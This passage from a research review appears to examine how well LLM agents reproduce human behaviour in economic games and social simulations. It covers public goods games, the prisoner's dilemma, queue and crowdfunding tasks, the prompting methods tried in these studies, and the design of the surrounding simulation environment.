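| Reacts moderately | 15% plus half of the neighbours' share | 30% | 40% |
| Reacts strongly | 6% plus four-fifths of the neighbours' share | 30% | 55% |

If people react moderately to their neighbours, the reward raises cooperation by 10 points. A simulation whose players ignore their neighbours would predict a rise of 5 points, and one whose players react strongly would predict 25. A researcher who checked only total cooperation before the reward could not tell these simulations apart. Llama 4 often reacted too strongly, so using it to test a policy could well produce a similar error.

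Lack of variety is also a problem, because populations with the same average cooperation rate can behave differently over many rounds. The average is 30% if every player cooperates 30% of the time, or if three players in ten always cooperate and the rest never do. If players could choose their partners, the cooperators in the second population might find one another and keep cooperating. This couldn't happen in the first population because it has no consistent cooperators.

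Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that a match at group level may be enough to forecast a total under conditions close to those of the original experiment. They argue that explaining behaviour or designing interventions also requires getting the individual reactions right.

### Whether models adjust during a game

A public goods game has the same conflict between private and shared interests. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and can put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets only 0.4 back. People usually start by giving about half. In the Swiss experiment Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds.

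Teo ran the game on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in 360 combinations of size, temperature, numerical precision, training and prompt wording. At every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, average contributions rose slightly, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Contributions fell in a few settings of one small model, but less steeply than they do among people.

Teo concludes that these models play at a fixed level of strategic reasoning, as defined by level-k theory and measured in the 11–20 game. On this account, a model retrieves the level that training has associated with the type of game and keeps it whatever happens during play. Larger models generally reason at a higher level, but even they do not revise it between rounds.

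Flat contributions alone are weak evidence that agents don't adjust to one another. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others had given on average, its own contribution rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The model could therefore respond to others much as people do. But four identical players who all start by giving 10 tokens and try to match one another will keep giving 10, even if each of them adjusts every round. A human group often includes someone who gives very little, and the others then give less in response. Some of what Teo attributes to a lack of adjustment may come from a lack of variety among the agents. Combining agents with different settings raised the spread of opening contributions from 0.109 to 0.179, on a measure where people score 0.200.

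Behavior at the end of the game is better evidence. In the last round, a contribution can no longer encourage others to give later, and people typically give somewhat less. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, which is sensible. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model gave its usual amount at every temperature except one.

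These results may apply only to smaller models. Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models in which frontier models did switch to defecting in the last round, and other studies in which reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, found that frontier models can play repeated rock-paper-scissors with deeper strategies than people use, which would also make them inaccurate stand-ins for people.

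Small models can also fail to cooperate more with a lasting partner, as people do. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small models with people over 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners changed, since a new partner cannot return a favour or punish a betrayal. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Microsoft's Phi Mini reversed the human pattern, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% when told that partners would change. The study appears to rest on one run per model and version, so small differences between the models mean little, but Qwen's lack of response to changing partners is clear.

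### Reading a leader's intentions

People respond to why someone acted as well as to what they did. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in a public goods game where a leader contributed 2, 5 or 8 of 10 tokens before the others decided. The leader chose the amount in half of the conditions, and the rules imposed it in the other half. They simulated 100 followers in each of the six conditions, repeated the simulation for a total of three runs, and ran the same experiment with 120 people.

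Across the six conditions, the agents' average contributions correlated with people's at 0.915. Both gave more when the leader had given more, and both gave more when the leader was forced to contribute an amount than when the leader chose the same amount. The researchers suggest that followers may blame a leader who freely chooses to give little.

The leader's contribution had an estimated effect of 0.794 on the agents and 0.491 on people, while forcing the leader had an estimated effect of 0.104 on the agents and 0.251 on people. The agents gave more weight than people did to the amount and less to the intention behind it. The paper's discussion calls the agents' response to intention "near-zero", although its results show a small, statistically significant effect. The correlation is high despite this weak response because the leader's contribution accounts for most of the differences among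 the six averages.

Wang and colleagues also report that the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. If these are ratios of variances, which are squared, the standard deviation would be about 4 to 17 times smaller. Either way, the agents lacked most of the variety seen in people, in a task where followers only had to respond to one earlier decision. The same loss occurs in surveys and one-shot games, so long interaction cannot be its original cause.

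In a longer classroom simulation from the same project, the researchers modelled how teachers divided their attention among 5,525 students, whose profiles came from a Chinese education survey. Between the early and late phases of the simulation, 1.8% of students who had received little attention came to receive a lot. In the survey, 16.6% made that move between two waves. The two periods are not directly comparable, but the simulated students seem to have been far less likely to make that move.

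Conversation in groups of models shows a similar lack of variety. *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* (2025) measured creativity and group cohesion in the text of 985 human games of Dungeons & Dragons, in which players invent a story together by describing what their characters do. Language models then played seven of those games with the same characters, opening scene and order of turns. These simulated games had five to seven players and lasted from 69 to 502 turns. They were less creative and more cohesive than the human games, and simple persona prompts did not make them match. The result is preliminary, because it rests on seven simulated games and measures based only on text, but it suggests that groups of models may wander off the subject or pursue different aims less often than human groups do.

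### Describing the situation and guiding the reasoning

Some of these failures may come from prompts that leave too much out. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, argue that people solve a problem by first working out what kind of situation they are in and then reasoning within it. A model that receives only the participants' instructions has to guess at both stages. Kong and colleagues therefore add to the prompt a description of the whole experiment (context formation) and advice on how to reason (context navigation).

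The main test is a game about queues. Four people decide in turn whether to buy a product that is worth either $3.50 or nothing, with equal probability. Each starts with $4 and pays $1 for every period of waiting, and each earlier purchase adds a period. In one condition, nobody knows what the product is worth. In the other, each buyer has a 50% chance of knowing, so a longer queue suggests that the product is valuable. People in this second condition buy less often when the queue is empty, and a long wait deters them less, than when nobody is informed.

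With ordinary instructions, GPT-4o ignored the information in the queue. It valued the product at $1.75, the average of its two possible values, and bought only if that exceeded the cost of waiting, so it bought after a wait of one period and never after a longer one. When the prompt described both conditions, GPT-4o became more cautious about an empty queue but still never bought after a longer wait. It reproduced both human effects only when the prompt also advised it to start with a belief, consider what the visible cue suggested and update the belief "with a mix of reasoning and intuition".

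Kong and colleagues tested two other tasks. In a crowdfunding game, inventors can promise investors a bonus if a project fails to attract enough money. People fund good projects more often when inventors choose whether to offer the bonus than when chance decides, because the offer can signal confidence. The other task, which involves no interaction, is to say whether someone would buy a household product at a given price. With ordinary instructions, the models often refused free products because they took the zero price for a mistake. The table shows how many models reproduced the human result with each prompt.

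| Task | Participants' instructions | With a description of the experiment | With the description and reasoning advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Crowdfunding | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Prices | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The first two rows cover GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and the price question also includes the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A description was enough for every model when the decision involved nobody else, but some models also needed the advice when the decision depended on what others knew or would do. This is the most direct evidence that interaction makes a task harder, although with only three tasks, something else about the price question could explain the difference.

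The gains are smaller than the table suggests, because success in the two interactive tasks only required a statistically significant effect in the right direction. In the queue game, GPT-4o reacted to an empty queue 37% as strongly as people did in the original study, while the change in its response to waiting was nearly twice as strong as theirs. The researchers also removed much of the repetition by running the queue game as separate one-off decisions, although the human groups had played 26 rounds, and by cutting the crowdfunding game from 40 rounds to 8. The results therefore show that better prompts can help a model interpret other people's actions, but they give little evidence of whether its behaviour would stay realistic over a long game.

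The reasoning advice is also open to two objections. First, for the crowdfunding game, it told the agents to state probabilities, apply Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a belief on new evidence) and compare expected payoffs. Few investors in a laboratory would do that, so the agents may have reached the human result through different reasoning. Second, Kong and colleagues based the advice on the original study's explanation of its own findings, which comes close to telling the model what to find. They acknowledge that this is impossible for a new experiment, because the explanation is what researchers want to test, and suggest developing the advice from pilot studies instead.

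They argue that memory cannot explain their success, since a model that remembered the published result should have reproduced it without help. But a full description of the experiment could also help a model recognise the study. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues renamed the choices in their game to prevent such recognition. A test on an unpublished experiment would be more convincing.

### What surrounds the agents

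Even agents that behaved exactly like people could produce an unrealistic society if the simulation around them were wrong. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that many researchers give agents personas, let them exchange messages and treat plausible conversation as evidence of realism. But much of what people do depends on rules, prices, enforcement and what a platform shows them. Researchers who simulate a social network without its recommendation system could attribute an effect to users' sociability when it really comes from how posts are ranked.

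In Li and Tao's account, each step of a simulation involves several decisions that programmers often leave implicit:

1. What each agent can see.
2. Which agents act, and in what order.
3. How their actions change the rules, resources and relationships that they face next.

The starting conditions also affect the results. If a researcher announces a new law in every agent's prompt, the whole population learns of it at once. In reality, some people would hear late and others never, so the simulation could exaggerate the law's immediate effect. The number of agents can matter too, because a sample of a few hundred may not include the rare group that starts a trend in a large population.

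In Wang and colleagues' simulation of how culture spreads, 100 language-model agents on a grid became more like their neighbours over 100 rounds, but many separate cultures survived. The simulation made similar neighbours more likely to interact. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had produced the same pattern in 1997 using that rule and agents that simply copied one another. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the language model contributed to the pattern, although the researchers credit the model's reasoning rather than fixed rules.

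Li and Tao recommend making these choices explicit, changing them one at a time, and checking whether the conclusions hold under different random seeds and prompt wordings. They acknowledge the opposing view that sufficiently human agents would produce realistic groups without much attention to their surroundings, and the worry that detailed rules would leave the language models with little to do. They reply that leaving out explicit rules only hides the assumptions in prompts and software.

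The network experiments suggest that a realistic environment isn't enough to make agents behave like people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues copied the students' networks, payoffs and sequence of shuffles, and the agents still reacted differently. One remaining difference was that each new prompt described only the previous round, while the students could remember earlier ones. Researchers could separate the possible causes by giving an agent the full history that one real student saw and asking it to predict that student's next choice. The agent's mistakes could not then affect later rounds, so any remaining error would come from how it reacts to other people.
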